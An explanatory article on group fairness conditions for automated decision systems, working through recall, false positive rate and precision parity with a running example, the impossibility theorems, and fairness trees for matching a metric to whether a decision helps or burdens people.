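# Choosing a group fairness condition to fit the decision: balance among actual positives, actual negatives, both, or everyone

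## What can be balanced, and among whom

Research on group fairness compares how automated decision systems treat groups of people, such as women and men. A group fairness condition requires some rate to be the same for each group. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, universities to screen applicants, courts to assess defendants, and welfare agencies to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. In each case, nobody can yet observe the fact the decision depends on. A bank does not know when someone applies for a loan whether they will repay it, so it predicts repayment from income and credit history and acts on the prediction. Some of these decisions are mistaken, and the mistakes may affect one group more than another.

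Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, point out that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has discussed 21 definitions of fairness and that the makers of the toolkit AI Fairness 360 advertise more than 71 metrics for bias. On their account, every group metric specifies the groups, the part of the population within which to compare them, and the property that should be equal. The choice of groups matters, since an audit that looks at gender and race separately can miss a harm to Black women, but metrics differ mainly in the part of the population they cover. An auditor can compare the groups across everyone, or only among people with similar credit histories, those who truly qualify, those who do not, or those whom the system selected. Most group conditions in the literature use one of these comparisons.

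### The decision, the recorded outcome and the four cells

D denotes the decision, with D = 1 for a person the system selects and D = 0 for everyone else. A decision is assistive if selection helps the person and punitive if selection burdens the person. In a lending programme, D = 1 means a loan, which is assistive. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied defendants awaiting trial in Florida, for whom D = 1 means detention, which is punitive. The same score can inform either kind of decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined instruments that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. She was concerned with uses in which a high score brings a stricter penalty, but she noted that some agencies use such scores to plan efforts at reducing risk, where a high score may bring a benefit.

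Y is the recorded outcome that matters to the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid or the claimant committed fraud. People with Y = 1 are the actual positives, and people with Y = 0 are the actual negatives. "Actual" here means only "according to the record", and records can be wrong. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are actual positives. A is the protected attribute, a trait such as sex, race, age or disability that defines the groups.

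Comparing D with Y sorts people into four cells. An actual positive is a true positive if the system selects them and a false negative if it doesn't. An actual negative is a false positive if selected and a true negative if not. Many systems compute a score and select everyone above a cut-off, so moving the cut-off moves people between cells. A group-specific threshold is a cut-off that differs by group so that a chosen fairness condition holds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

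Suppose a system selects people from two groups of 1,000 each. Half of Group A and a quarter of Group B are actual positives. The arithmetic is the same whether the people selected receive a grant or a visit from an investigator.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 250 |
| – selected (true positives) | 400 | 200 |
| – passed over (false negatives) | 100 | 50 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 750 |
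| – selected (false positives) | 100 | 150 |
| – passed over (true negatives) | 400 | 600 |
| Everyone selected | 500 | 350 |

Overall accuracy, the share of people whom the system classifies correctly, is 80% in both groups, but accuracy alone is a poor guide. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that occurs in fewer than 1% of people. A system that declares everybody healthy is over 99% accurate but finds no cancer. Rates that divide one cell by the number of people in a particular set are more informative. Recall is the share of actual positives whom the system selects, the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom it selects, and precision is the share of selected people who are actual positives.

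People confuse these measures mainly because one cell can appear in several of them. For example, the 150 false positives in Group B are 20% of that group's 750 actual negatives, which is the false positive rate. They are also 43% of the 350 people selected from the group, which leaves a precision of 57%. Neither percentage is more correct than the other.

### Comparing everyone

The simplest comparison takes in whole groups. Selection-rate parity requires the share of people selected to be the same in each:

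P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b) for any two groups a and b.

Balance among everyone requires selecting the same share of each group, so a group twice the size should receive twice as many selections. The system in the running example fails this condition because it selects 50% of Group A and 35% of Group B.

Requiring equal rejection rates is the same as requiring equal selection rates, because the system rejects everyone it does not select. Hertweck and Heitz describe looking at rejections as only a different framing of the same fact. Groups A and B have selection rates of 50% and 35% and rejection rates of 50% and 65%, so the gap is 15 percentage points either way. The software library Fairlearn can also compare selection rates as a ratio, and a ratio changes if rejection rates are used instead. Group B's selection rate is 70% of Group A's, while Group A's rejection rate is 77% of Group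 B's.

Selection-rate parity does not constrain who is selected within a group, because its formula does not include Y. Suppose the system kept its careful selections in Group A but chose 500 people from Group B at random. Both selection rates would be 50%, but the random draw would select only about 125 of Group B's 250 actual positives, a recall of 50% compared with 80% in Group A. *Machine learning fairness notions*, a survey by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), gives a milder example with job applicants. The system recommends hiring 60% of the men and 60% of the women, yet it rejects half of the qualified women.

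Conditional parity is a narrower condition that compares only people who are alike in some feature a decision-maker may legitimately take into account. It requires groups to have equal selection rates at every value of that feature, so a difference at one value violates it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the number of prior convictions, so Black and white defendants with the same number should be detained at the same rate. In one of Makhlouf and colleagues' small data sets, the system selects both the woman and the man with twelve years of education and eight of experience. But among applicants with eight years of education and two of experience, it selects both men and only one of two women, so the condition fails.

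Conditioning on a legitimate feature can change whether decisions appear biased. Fairlearn's guide, *Common fairness metrics*, gives the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Men were more likely than women to get in overall, but women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women. The conclusion depends on whether the feature is in fact legitimate. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) warns that conditioning on a proxy for the protected attribute may hide the disparity that the audit was meant to find.

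### Comparing actual positives and actual negatives

Other conditions bring in the recorded outcome. Balance among actual positives requires equal recall across groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal recall across groups under the name equal opportunity. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. Equal recall also means equal false negative rates, because the two rates add up to one within each group.

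There is another way to read it, in terms of who ends up in the selected pool. For any group,

share of the true positives = share of the actual positives × (the group's recall ÷ overall recall).

If recall is the same in every group, the bracket equals 1 and the two shares are equal, so the people correctly selected have the same group composition as the actual positives. Group B makes up 250 of the 750 actual positives, or one third, and 200 of the 600 people the system correctly selects, also one third. If recall in Group B dropped to 40%, the group would make up only 100 of 500, or one fifth. Conversely, if the two compositions match, recall must be equal across groups.

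Makhlouf and colleagues give a starker example. An employer has 20 male applicants, of whom 16 are qualified, and 20 female applicants, of whom two are qualified. It makes nine offers, all to qualified people. Equal recall requires eight offers to men and one to a woman. Women make up half of the applicants but only a ninth of the qualified applicants and a ninth of those offered jobs. Whether the employer should be content with that result is a moral question.

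Only the correctly selected people mirror the groups' shares of the actual positives. Group B makes up 350 of the 850 people the system selects in the running example, or 41%, well above its third of the actual positives. Group B has more actual negatives than Group A, so the same false positive rate produces more mistaken selections there.

Recall does not register those mistakes at all. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a hiring table in which the system selects one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men. Recall is 50% for both. The system also selects 94 of the 95 unqualified men, and it rejects the only unqualified woman. Balance among actual positives holds perfectly. Anyone who minds the 94 needs balance among actual negatives, which requires equal false positive rates:

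P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this predictive equality. In their setting, it requires that, among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime if released, courts detain the same share of each racial group.

Equalized odds, also from Hardt and colleagues, imposes both balances at once. The running example satisfies it, with recall at 80% and the false positive rate at 20% in each group, and selection rates still differ by 15 points. The reason is that a selection rate is a weighted average:

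selection rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

For Group A that gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, and for Group B 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. Under equalized odds the gap between two groups is therefore

(recall − false positive rate) × difference in base rates,

here 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if the system selects actual negatives as readily as actual positives, in which case it is not predicting anything. A more accurate system makes the gap wider. With no mistakes at all, selection rates would equal the base rates, 50% and 25%. Hardt and colleagues count it against selection-rate parity that it rules out even this perfect predictor.

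A system can meet equalized odds without meeting selection-rate parity, as the example above shows, so the Fairlearn guide is mistaken to describe equalized odds as the stricter condition. Google's fairness glossary for developers gives another example, in which two peoples from *Gulliver's Travels* apply to a university. Of 100 Lilliputians, 90 are qualified, and of 100 Brobdingnagians, ten are. The university admits half of the qualified applicants and a fifth of the unqualified applicants from each nation. These rates satisfy equalized odds, but the university admits 47% of the Lilliputians and 23% of the Brobdingnagians.

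### Comparing the people selected

Among people whom the system has selected there is no sense in comparing selection rates, since everyone has D = 1. What can still differ is Y. Precision parity requires the same share of actual positives among the selected in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

Chouldechova, like many others, calls equal precision across groups predictive parity. For a lender, it means that approved women repay at the same rate as approved men. Grazioso and colleagues observe that recall and the false positive rate concern what a person of a given kind can expect from the system, while precision concerns how far a decision-maker can rely on the system's verdict. In the running example, the verdict is right for 80% of those selected from Group A and 57% of those selected from Group B, although the groups have identical error rates. The gap is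 wider in Google's admissions table, at 96% and 22%.

Equal precision does not guarantee that the groups have equal shares of actual positives among the people rejected. In the example, actual positives make up 100 of the 500 people rejected in Group A (20%) and 50 of the 650 rejected in Group B (8%). Sufficiency is a stronger condition. As the list of criteria in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows, it requires the share of actual positives to be equal across groups among the selected and also among the rejected.

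Precision parity is also easy to confuse with calibration, a property of scores. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score are actual positives equally often in every group. Chouldechova explains why calibration does not guarantee precision parity. If everyone scoring above 4 is selected, and those selected mostly score 5 in one group and 9 in the other, the second group's selected members will more often be actual positives even though the score is calibrated.

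The following table gathers the conditions with the names most often given to them and the values in the running example.

| Condition | Whom it compares | Other names | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity | Everyone | Demographic parity, statistical parity, independence | 50% | 35% |
| Conditional parity | People alike in a legitimate feature | Conditional statistical parity | Depends on the feature | Depends on the feature |
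| Balance among actual positives | People with Y = 1 | Equal opportunity | 80% | 80% |
| Balance among actual negatives | People with Y = 0 | Predictive equality | 20% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | People with Y = 1 and, separately, people with Y = 0 | Separation, error rate balance | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Precision parity | People with D = 1 | Predictive parity | 80% | 57% |

### Two meanings of "positive outcome"

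Much of the confusion in this field comes from the phrase "positive class". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines it as "the class you are testing for" and gives a tumour and spam as examples. The positive class need not be good, and Chouldechova's positives are people who reoffend. David Weinberger, in *AI Outside In*, a series written for a Google research group, remarks that even professionals stumble over this because it is easy to confuse a positive classification with a positive trait. If the task is to find cups that are not full, a full cup in the "not full" bin is a false positive.

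A second difficulty is that writers on fairness use "positive outcome" and similar phrases sometimes for a favourable decision and sometimes for an actual positive. When Grazioso and colleagues write of equal rates of "favourable outcomes", they mean the system's predictions. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which documents a software package, treats "positive outcomes" as things the system can miss, so there the phrase refers to facts about people. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a survey, also uses it for a fact, defining precision as the probability that someone with a positive prediction goes on to experience "a positive outcome". An official who tells a contractor to "equalise positive outcomes" could therefore be asking for selection-rate parity, which the running example fails by 15 points, or for balance among actual positives, which it meets exactly.

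The ambiguity goes back to the founding paper, in which Hardt and colleagues suggest that Y = 1 can often be seen as the "advantaged" outcome. Their examples are repaying a loan, getting into college and being promoted. Repaying is the borrower's behaviour, whereas admission is the college's decision. If past admissions serve as Y, the actual positives are the applicants the old committee admitted, and recall measures the share of them a new system would also admit. Elsewhere the paper uses defaulting as its example of Y. This reverses the effect of the condition, because if D = 1 still means receiving a loan, equal recall would give defaulters in each group the same chance of getting one.

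In a punitive decision such as pretrial detention, where Y = 1 for people who would commit a violent crime, defendants who pose no danger are the actual negatives. The condition that compares them is balance among actual negatives, not equal opportunity. Someone who knows equal opportunity from lending, where it protects creditworthy applicants, may wrongly assume that it protects these defendants too.

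The best-known dispute in the field was partly about which people to compare. It concerned COMPAS, a commercial instrument that American courts use to rate defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, found that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute some of the bitterness that followed to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness. Clearer terms would have shown sooner that the two sides were comparing different sets of defendants, but would not have ended the dispute, because both findings were correct.

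## Which conditions can hold at the same time

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could be right because the recorded base rates of Black and white defendants differed. A group's base rate mathematically links its recall, false positive rate and precision, so when base rates differ, making some of these three measures equal across groups usually makes the others unequal.

### An identity between the rates

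Take a group with base rate p. True positives make up a share p × recall of the group, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore

PPV = p × recall ÷ [p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR].

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × recall.

Chouldechova published this identity with recall written as 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. The identity uses only counts, so it holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The term p/(1 − p) is the number of actual positives per actual negative. In the running example, it is 1 in Group A and 1/3 in Group B.

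In that example recall is 80% in both groups, but precision is 80% in Group A and only 57% in Group B. Suppose the designers improve the system until precision in Group B is also 80%, with recall unchanged. The identity then fixes the false positive rates:

- Group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%
- Group B: 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 6.7%

Group B now has 50 false positives instead of 150, and an actual negative in Group A is three times as likely to be selected as one in Group B. Changing the cut-off or retraining the system cannot remove that factor of three while recall and precision are equal across the two groups and some selections are mistaken. Group B also cannot keep its old false positive rate of 20% and reach a precision of 80%. Even if the system found all 250 actual positives, the 150 false positives would limit precision to 62.5%.

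### The two impossibility theorems

By Chouldechova's theorem, groups with equal precision but different base rates cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. In the COMPAS data, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

Equal recall, equal false positive rates and equal precision can all hold at once in two standard cases. If base rates are equal, p/(1 − p) is the same in each group, so a system that satisfies equalized odds also has equal precision. If prediction is perfect, recall and precision are 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. For yes-or-no decisions, *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the exact exception is slightly broader than perfect prediction and covers any system that makes no false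 positives or finds no true positives. For example, a system that selects 40% of the actual positives in each group and nobody else meets all three conditions, even though it misses the other 60%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores between 0 and 1 that estimate the probability that someone is an actual positive. They consider three conditions:

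- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score v, a share v are actual positives.
- Balance for the positive class: the average score of actual positives is the same in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: the average score of actual negatives is the same in each group.

Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, meaning that the system's information about each person determines whether they are an actual positive.

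The proof is short. Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to its number of actual positives. Call the average score of actual negatives x and that of actual positives y. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so in each group

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

In the running example, this gives x = 1 − y for Group A and x = (1 − y)/3 for Group B. Both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, so the conditions no longer conflict. Giving everyone the base rate as their score then meets all three conditions, but that score does not distinguish between people.

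### Scores and yes-or-no decisions

A condition that holds for a score may fail once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose every actual positive in one group scores 0.6, while in another group half score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, but a cut-off of 0.5 gives a recall of 100% in the first group and 50% in the second.

Applying a cut-off doesn't preserve calibration either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common cut-off of 0.5, precision is 73.1% in the first group and 68.5% in the second. The false positive rates are much further apart, at 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates differ in the opposite direction, at 28.2% and 52.6%.

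Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that calibration is unusual because applying a common cut-off to a calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision across groups. By contrast, if the whole distribution of scores among actual positives is the same in every group, and likewise among actual negatives, any common cut-off gives equal error rates. They propose using a different selection rule for each group, with some people selected by lot, to equalise both precision and the share of actual positives among the people rejected. Their method can also find the rule of this kind that comes closest to equalized odds.

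Kleinberg and colleagues treat a yes-or-no decision as a score with only two values, so their theorem requires sufficiency among the people rejected as well as those selected. The system that selects 40% of actual positives and nobody else fails this test. In the running example, actual positives would make up 37.5% of those rejected in Group A and 16.7% in Group B.

The difference between scores and yes-or-no decisions also matters for selection-rate parity. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, no score can both have the same distribution in the two groups and mean the same thing in each. Yet a yes-or-no decision can easily satisfy both selection-rate parity and precision parity, for example by selecting 250 people from each group, with 200 actual positives among each 250.

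### Sets of conditions that fit together

In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examined which combinations of conditions are possible for yes-or-no decisions. They considered seven conditions: selection-rate parity, equal recall, equal false positive rates, precision parity, an equal share of actual positives among the rejected, equal accuracy, and "treatment equality", which requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group. Each condition is an equation in the four cells of each group's confusion matrix. They counted a combination as possible if, for a range of unequal base rates, the cells could vary over some range and still satisfy every condition in the combination.

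All 21 pairs passed, as did five of the 35 triples, but no set of four did. Twelve of the passing sets, seven pairs and five triples, are maximal, meaning that no other condition can be added to them.

The running example already satisfies one of the five triples: equal recall, equal false positive rates and equal accuracy. The system is right about 80% of actual positives and 80% of actual negatives in each group, so its accuracy is 80% whatever the mix of the two. Another triple is equal recall, precision parity and treatment equality, where the first two conditions guarantee the third. When precision in Group B rises to 80%, each group has as many false negatives as false positives, 100 of each in Group A and 50 of each in Group B. Swapping the roles of actual positives and actual negatives gives a third triple: equal false positive rates, an equal share of actual positives among the rejected,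 and treatment equality. Precision parity can also hold alongside equal accuracy and an equal share of actual positives among the rejected, but only for some base rates.

The remaining triple, selection-rate parity with equalized odds, is possible only in a trivial sense. Defrance and De Bie include it but note that the decisions must then be independent of the truth. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an invented example of a bank that screens mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repaid on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. In both groups, the system preselects 30% of the people who repaid and 30% of those who did not. This satisfies selection-rate parity and equalized odds, but the bank could have got the same result by selecting 30% of applicants at random.

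Passing a longer list of tests would not prove that a system is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the two groups' data differ at all, even a system that passes every test on a finite list will show a difference between the groups on some other comparison.

### Tolerating small gaps

The theorems concern exact equality, but few auditors would object to a gap of one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How nearly depends on the size of the gaps allowed.

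Matsui Smola and Smola give an upper bound on the average distance between calibrated scores and true outcomes, which are 0 or 1. The bound is the largest tolerated gap in average scores divided by the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 25 points apart, as in the running example, the bound is 0.2, which only a good predictor can meet. With the same tolerance and base rates 10 points apart, the bound is 0.5, which every calibrated score meets.

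Under equalized odds, selection rates in the running example differ by 15 points. The designers can reduce this gap by letting recall or the false positive rate differ between groups. But Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in recall and false positive rate cannot fall below 15 points unless the system gets worse at telling actual positives from actual negatives. Defrance and De Bie consider a looser version of selection-rate parity, which requires the lower selection rate to be at least a given percentage of the higher one. In the running example, it is 70% of the higher one. Raising this to 80% while keeping equalized odds and a recall of 80% would require increasing the false positive rate from 20% to about 34% in both groups.

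*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) is the most optimistic work. It counts the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that stay within a given tolerance, using whole percentages and many pairs of base rates. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points, and more when the base rates were near 50%. Solutions were also easier to find when systems were more accurate or selected fewer people. Dividing people into finer groups, such as by race and sex together, tends to widen the differences in base rates, which makes solutions scarcer.

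In the running example, recall, precision and the false positive rate can each be within 5 points across the two groups, even though the base rates differ by 25 points. If recall is 80% in both groups and precision is 90% in Group A and 85% in Group B, the false positive rates are 8.9% and 4.7%. But an actual negative in Group A is still almost twice as likely to be selected as one in Group B. When rates are low, a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative disparity, so anyone setting a tolerance should also check the ratio.

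Bell and colleagues also tested 16 prediction tasks from five real data sets. For each task, they checked whether any list of people could approximately meet all three conditions if 30% of the people on it were included by mistake. For predicting employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, lists of every length worked. For diabetes in Bangladesh, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists covering 5% to 10% of the patients worked. For a Ukrainian-language exam, no list worked, even though the base rates were close, at 4% and 11%. The researchers built the lists using known outcomes, so the experiment shows whether an acceptable selection exists, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may not find it.

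### Which pairs force a choice

If base rates differ and the system is useful but makes both false positives and false negatives, equalized odds cannot hold together with either selection-rate parity or precision parity. For scores, calibration and equal score distributions also cannot hold together. But any two of the four simplest conditions can. The table shows one way to satisfy each pair in the running example, with Group A's value first.

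| Conditions satisfied | Selection rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall and equal false positive rates | 50%, 35% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 57% |
| Equal recall and precision parity | 50%, 25% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 6.7% | 80%, 80% |
| Equal false positive rates and precision parity | 20%, 30% | 32%, 96% | 8%, 8% | 80%, 80% |
| Selection-rate parity and equal recall | 50%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 40% | 80%, 40% |
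| Selection-rate parity and equal false positive rates | 35%, 35% | 50%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 71%, 57% |
| Selection-rate parity and precision parity | 25%, 25% | 40%, 80% | 10%, 6.7% | 80%, 80% |

Balance among actual positives and balance among actual negatives can hold together, and a perfect predictor satisfies both. Equal recall and precision parity are also compatible with perfect prediction, but when prediction is imperfect, they require a lower false positive rate in the group with the lower base rate. Equal false positive rates and precision parity are a poor combination here. Unless the system makes no false positives, recall in Group A must be a third of recall in Group B, so the system misses at least two thirds of Group A's actual positives. Any pair that includes selection-rate parity rules out perfect prediction.

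Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates before imposing selection-rate parity, and the check is also useful before adopting any other pair in the table. If the base rates are close, the chooser may be able to satisfy several conditions well enough. If they are far apart, satisfying one pair makes the remaining rates differ between groups. For instance, under selection-rate parity and equal recall, the system mistakenly selects 300 people from Group B and 100 from Group A. A mistaken selection benefits the person if it brings a grant but harms them if it brings an investigation.

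## Working out whom each kind of error hurts

The same kind of error can help people in one programme and harm them in another, so a designer cannot tell from the data alone which errors to balance across groups. The designer has to find out how each result affects the person.

### Filling in the four cells

In *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, a workshop at a public policy conference, Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023) taught a simple way to do this. Participants drew the four cells and wrote in each whether the result helps or harms. The organisers filled in the grid for a programme that chooses patients for diabetes screening.

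| | Screened | Not screened |
|---|---|---|
| Patient needs screening | Patient: helped | Patient: harmed |
| Patient does not need screening | Patient: roughly neutral. Administrator: wasted money | Patient: neutral. Administrator: good |

Two of the cells are mistakes, but only failing to screen someone who needs it harms the patient. This mistake can happen only to actual positives, so the condition to use is balance among actual positives.

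In a fraud investigation, the harmful error is the false positive. An honest claimant who is investigated suffers stress and perhaps a suspended payment, while a fraudster whom the system misses gains from the error. An investigation also burdens a fraudster who is caught, but that is not an error. Since only actual negatives can be wrongly investigated, the condition to use is balance among actual negatives.

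"Assistive" and "punitive" are shorthand for these two patterns. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) illustrates them with two housing programmes. One gives people housing assistance to reduce their risk of homelessness, and the other inspects housing and can impose fines and repair costs. The paper recommends looking at false negatives when a decision is mainly assistive, and at false positives when the decision could hurt people or is very expensive.

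The advice about expense confuses reducing false positives with equalizing their rates across groups. An unnecessary screening costs the agency money, which is a good reason to want fewer false positives overall. But because the patients lose little, the expense does not justify requiring the same false positive rate for women and men.

### The Aequitas fairness tree

Aequitas is an open-source toolkit for auditing decision systems. Before its release, data scientists and policymakers tried it on real projects, and both complained that it offered many metrics and no guidance on which one suited their problem. Saleiro and colleagues therefore worked with policymakers to design a "fairness tree", a flowchart of questions that ends in a metric. The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* (2022) reproduces the tree and explains each step:

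1. Does the user care about who is represented among the people selected, or about errors? Representation leads to selection-rate parity or, if the user prefers, to equal numbers from each group whatever the groups' sizes.
2. If errors matter, does the user trust the recorded outcomes? A user who doesn't reaches counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision as a member of another group.
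3. Is the decision punitive or assistive? Punitive decisions lead to measures of false positives and assistive decisions to measures of false negatives.
4. If the decision is assistive, can the programme serve most people in need or only a small fraction? A small fraction leads to equal recall.
5. Otherwise, which people should the comparison cover? For each kind of decision there are three options.

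The table shows the options at the fifth step, with their values in the running example.

| Decision | People compared | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone | False positives as a share of the group | 10% | 15% |
| Punitive | People selected | False positives as a share of those selected | 20% | 43% |
| Punitive | Actual negatives | False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
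| Assistive | Everyone | False negatives as a share of the group | 10% | 5% |
| Assistive | People passed over | False negatives as a share of those passed over | 20% | 8% |
| Assistive | Actual positives | False negative rate | 20% | 20% |

The last step can change which group is worse off. If selection leads to an investigation, Group B is worse off by two of the three measures and the groups are equal by the third. If selection leads to a grant, Group A is worse off by two measures.

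Suppose an agency uses a system to identify people who need help, and requires that the people in need whom it misses make up 10% of each group. If half of Group A and a quarter of Group B need help, the system misses 20% of those in need in Group A and 40% in Group B. A person in need is then twice as likely to go without help in Group B. The 10% figure hides this difference because it is a share of everyone in the group, and most of Group B never needed help.

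The other options can still be useful when information is missing. The City of Amsterdam points out that an agency can check whether the people it selected committed fraud, but usually knows little about the fraudsters it missed. It can therefore calculate precision more easily than measures that depend on those missed cases. But precision parity may not protect honest claimants. Even with equal precision and recall, honest people in Group A of the running example are three times as likely to be investigated as honest people in Group B.

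The fourth question matters because Aequitas compares groups by dividing one group's rate by another's, so a recall test and a false negative rate test can give different results, even though equal recall and equal false negative rates are the same condition. Saleiro and colleagues give the example of accepting ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Suppose a small programme reaches 4% of the women who need it and 2% of the men. The ratio of recalls, men to women, is 0.5, which fails. But the programme misses 98% of the men and 96% of the women, a ratio of 1.02, which passes. In a programme that reaches nearly everyone, the ratio of false negative rates can fail while the ratio of recalls passes.

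The tree also has no branch for a decision that can both help and harm, and its conditions only require rates to be equal across groups. A fraud unit that wrongly investigates 60% of honest people in every group satisfies balance among actual negatives, so the agency needs to cap that rate too.

### Other versions of the tree

Amsterdam's handbook keeps the Aequitas tree and adds equalized odds for decisions with both assistive and punitive effects. This fills an important gap, but the handbook gives the formula for precision under the heading of equalized odds. An analyst who used that formula on the running example would get 80% and 57% and wrongly conclude that the system fails equalized odds, which it satisfies exactly. The handbook also mislabels the selection rate as "Positive Predictive Value", which is another name for precision.

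The AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that maintains tools for testing AI systems, reduces the tree to three questions. The user says whether fairness means equal representation, few wrong predictions or many correct ones, then whose treatment matters most, and finally whether the decision depends heavily on the model. In the foundation's hiring example, the user cares most about qualified candidates receiving offers and a human reviews the model's output, so the answers lead to equal recall.

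This version is quick to use but less suited to burdens such as investigations, because its second question is about qualified and unqualified people "receiving opportunity". The third question is also doubtful. The guide uses it to decide whether the denominator should be the model's predictions or the true values, so heavier reliance on the model would point towards precision. But a qualified candidate wrongly rejected loses the same job whether or not a human reviewed the file. The foundation's list of metrics also swaps the definitions of false negative rate parity and false positive rate parity, so someone who followed it to protect honest claimants would compare errors among fraudsters instead.

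The tree by Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang (2025), in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, does not descend from Aequitas. It extends a 2023 tree by Baresi, Criscuolo and Ghezzi, which begins by asking whether past knowledge is relevant and then whether the user cares about wrong predictions, correct predictions or both. The new part adds seven causal measures. One is the total causal effect, the change in the probability of a decision if one could intervene to change the protected attribute:

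P(decision | do(A = 1)) − P(decision | do(A = 0)).

Here "do" means setting the attribute rather than observing people who already have it. Another measure includes only the effect along chosen causal paths. An auditor could use it to ask whether sex affects a hiring decision through one path, such as the applicant's choice of degree.

Causal measures address why the groups' results differ, which error rates leave open. But they require a diagram of what causes what, and Criscuolo and colleagues acknowledge that several diagrams may fit the same data equally well. They have not yet tested the tree in real use. Their description of it doesn't include a question about whether selection helps or burdens people, so a user would still have to fill in the four cells first.

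### Decisions that defeat a simple label

Diabetes screening fits the assistive label because an unnecessary test does little harm, but in cancer screening both kinds of error can harm patients. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) describes a system that predicts the risk of skin cancer. A patient whom it wrongly rates as low-risk may have a lower chance of survival, and one whom it wrongly rates as high-risk may undergo dangerous and costly treatment unnecessarily. The grid therefore points to equalized odds. With equalized odds, nobody has to decide which harm is worse before comparing the groups, although someone must still decide that to set the cut-off.

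A loan can also harm the person who receives it. Here Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Refusing such an applicant is a harmful mistake, which is why lending is the standard example for equal opportunity. But if a bank gives a large mortgage to someone who then defaults, loses the house and cannot borrow again, that false positive hurts the borrower as well as the bank. Equal recall does nothing to prevent such errors. Adding selection-rate parity does not help either, since in the running example the two conditions together would leave Group B with three times as many borrowers harmed this way as Group A. The right condition can differ between two products from the same bank, because the loss on a small unsecured loan may fall almost entirely on the lender, and balance among actual positives may then be enough.

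A programme that helps some people and stigmatises others is harder still. For example, a school might use a model to pick pupils for extra teaching in a separate room. A struggling pupil who is picked may catch up, but one who was already doing well gains nothing and gets a reputation for being slow. So far this resembles the cancer case, and equalized odds fits.

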